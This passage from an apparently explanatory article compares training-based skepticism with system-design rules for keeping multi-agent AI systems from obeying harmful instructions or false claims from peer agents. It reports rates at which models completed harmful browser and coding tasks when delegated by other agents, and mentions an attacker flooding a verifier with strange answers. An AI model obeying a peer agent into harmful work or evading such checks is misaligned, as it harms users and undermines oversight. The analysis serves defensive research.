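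These results support the case for architecture, but the results for other models support the case for training. The design hardly mattered for the strongest model, GPT-5.4, in the browser and coding settings. It completed at most 3% of the harmful browser tasks and none of the coding tasks, however the researchers divided the roles. Qwen3-VL completed 9% of the browser tasks when it worked alone and 40% with two specialists. In a third setting, where agents controlled a desktop computer, even strong models became more vulnerable when a lead agent delegated the work.

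GPT-5.4 is more capable than GPT-4o and was trained differently, so its results can't be attributed to safety training alone. They may also generalize poorly to false claims from peers, which are often harder to recognize than harmful requests, as Tan and colleagues' training results suggest. In both cases, a model can only judge what the system's design lets it read.

### What developers ask of their models

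Anthropic says its constitution for Claude (dated January 21, 2026) plays "a crucial role" in training and directly shapes the model's behavior. The constitution's rule about instructions from subagents is therefore an attempt to build skepticism into the model, while Claude Code's ban on teammates approving permission requests applies a similar principle in software. The ban still holds if a peer persuades the model. However, it covers only permission requests, while the trained rule is meant to cover any instruction.

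Like OpenAI's chain of command, these rules cover instructions, not whether a peer's claims are true. *Three ways to make Claude’s constitution better*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, says that the constitution "doesn't really consider inter-agent and inter-model communication". This is overstated, since the constitution has a rule on subagents.

### Where each approach breaks down

Trained skepticism is least reliable on claims unlike those the model was trained on, such as a report about a log it has never seen. Training on more kinds of claims would help, but the developer would still have to guess which kinds the agent will meet.

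Fixed rules handle surprising but true claims poorly. SecMAS drops an answer because it is unusual, and Proof-Carrying Messages can confirm that tests ran but not that the diagnosis is right. A stricter rule doesn't help, because the information that would justify an exception is in the content, which the rule doesn't assess.

Combining changes to the model and the system has worked better than either alone in at least one case. The two-stage structure of Epistemic Context Learning helped Qwen2.5-3B even without training, and training within that structure helped further. The best mix varies with the model. On KAIROS, large models benefited from a prompt, while small ones needed training.

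A developer could also have the rule flag surprising answers and a model judge them. SecMAS already scores every answer, so a program could send the lowest-scoring one to a verifier instead of discarding it. Suppose a lone dissenter is right 10% of the time and acting on the majority's wrong answer would waste ten hours. Ignoring the dissenter then has an expected loss of one hour, so a reliable half-hour check is worthwhile. If the dissenter is right only 3% of the time, the expected loss is 18 minutes and the check isn't worthwhile. An attacker could use up the verifier's time by sending strange answers, so the developer would need to limit how many checks one agent can trigger.
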